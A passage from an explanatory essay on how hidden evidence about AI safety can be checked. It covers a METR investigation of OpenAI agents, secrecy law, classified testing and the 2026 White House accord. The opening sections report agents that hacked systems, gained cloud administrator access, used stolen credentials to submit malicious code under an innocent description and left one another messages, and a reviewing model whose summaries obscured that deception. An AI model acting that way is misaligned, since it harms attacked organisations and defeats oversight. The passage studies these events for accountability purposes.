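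OpenAI's terms limited what the investigation could show. It covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI added, and a period OpenAI defined. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues could not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period the investigation covered. They also could not question the research model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

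The researchers had too much text to read in the time available, so they had to leave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5 percent. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was examining. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

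METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The published report begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding would therefore have had to let the report disclose the removal or persuade the researchers to sign a false statement.

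The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They wrote that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI calls the investigation independent. The researchers' account supports that description as it applies to the findings, but OpenAI still decided how much the researchers could examine.

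METR had asked for much more. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The US National Transportation Safety Board already investigates air crashes in a similar way. It can legally demand evidence and writes its own conclusions, although the airline and the manufacturer help gather the facts. People who sue for damages may not use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation.

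### What may lawfully stay hidden

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and risk summaries, but lets them leave out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. A developer may therefore hide something for purely commercial reasons, but it should say so. Readers can't check the stated reason against the missing text, but officials could if they obtained the full version, so the duty to keep it matters. The public also has no right under California's open-records law to see the incident reports that developers send to the state.

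The European code gives officials more information than the public. Companies that sign it send their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. They publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. Officials might catch a false claim in the full report, but people who can't see that report have to rely on them to do so.

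Classified tests are harder still to check, but sometimes an open test isn't possible. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know secret information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, found a partial solution with Anthropic in 2025. Its experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share, and Anthropic used it to train a filter for nuclear questions. Outsiders can test whether that filter blocks harmless physics homework, even though they can't see all the knowledge behind it. They can check less about the classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026, because they don't know which models it covers.

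### Ways to test secret evidence

People who can't see secret evidence can still ask whether a competent critic has seen it. The best precedent is the National Research Council's committee on cryptography, many of whose members had security clearances. Such experts are less useful if they can report only to the officials whose claims they are checking.

Some British courts appoint special advocates, who are lawyers with clearances to see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person it affects. After seeing the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. So someone with an innocent explanation may never learn what they need to explain. Howard Morland had the same difficulty in the hydrogen bomb case.

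Judges who hear only the government's side do worse, because they can't easily notice a missing fact when nobody present has a reason to mention it. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that authorises secret intelligence surveillance approved nearly 34,000 requests and refused 11. Its defenders point out that judges often made officials change or withdraw a weak request before formally deciding on it. But the court approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

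Deadlines and published reasons also make safety claims easier to check. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove to the court that the ban is justified. Judge Patel later applied the same standard to the export rules for encryption. The Fable 5 letter of June 2026 would have failed it, since Lutnick neither explained the restriction nor had to defend it before a judge. An official could publish the reason in general terms, such as "this jailbreak works on most requests and no other public model can do the same", without describing the method. Other companies could then dispute the claim about other public models.

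Since 1996, a panel of senior American officials has heard appeals from people after an agency refused their request to declassify a document. The panel has released more text in roughly seven in ten of the documents it has decided. Its members come from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government that keep secrets, so they have no obvious bias towards openness. Its decisions show that agencies often hide more than their own colleagues think necessary. However, people probably appeal the least convincing refusals, so the share of all secrets that are needless could be lower than seven in ten.

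If restrictions have expiry dates, critics don't have to appeal to end them. The US government automatically declassifies most historically valuable records after 25 years unless an agency justifies an exemption. That is far too long for AI, where a competitor may match a restricted model within months. A restriction on a model could lapse after, say, 90 days unless officials presented new evidence for renewing it.

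### Disclosure, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Companies have lately published less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 kinds of information. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. The researchers had changed the companies and many of the questions, so the fall can't be attributed to growing secrecy alone. A high score shows that a company has published a lot, but it is weak evidence that the company's model is safe.

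The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could see things that no published document contains. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and in June staff decided to let an alarming test continue. Wijk and colleagues arrived at the end of July, but evaluators already working there might have questioned that decision in time. But embedded evaluators might also come to share their coworkers' outlook, and a company that can end their access will always have some influence over them. A right to publish without the company's approval would make them more independent than a longer stay would.

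On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch
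- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditor.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord, which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the companies will meet to set standards and best practices themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. So the companies choose and pay their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, not to the public.

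A second meeting on 3 December added deadlines. According to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls by the same date. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. CNA reports that the companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

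In the December statement, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and software makers have as much reason to ask for evidence for this reassurance as for a warning, since they would suffer much of the damage if it were wrong.
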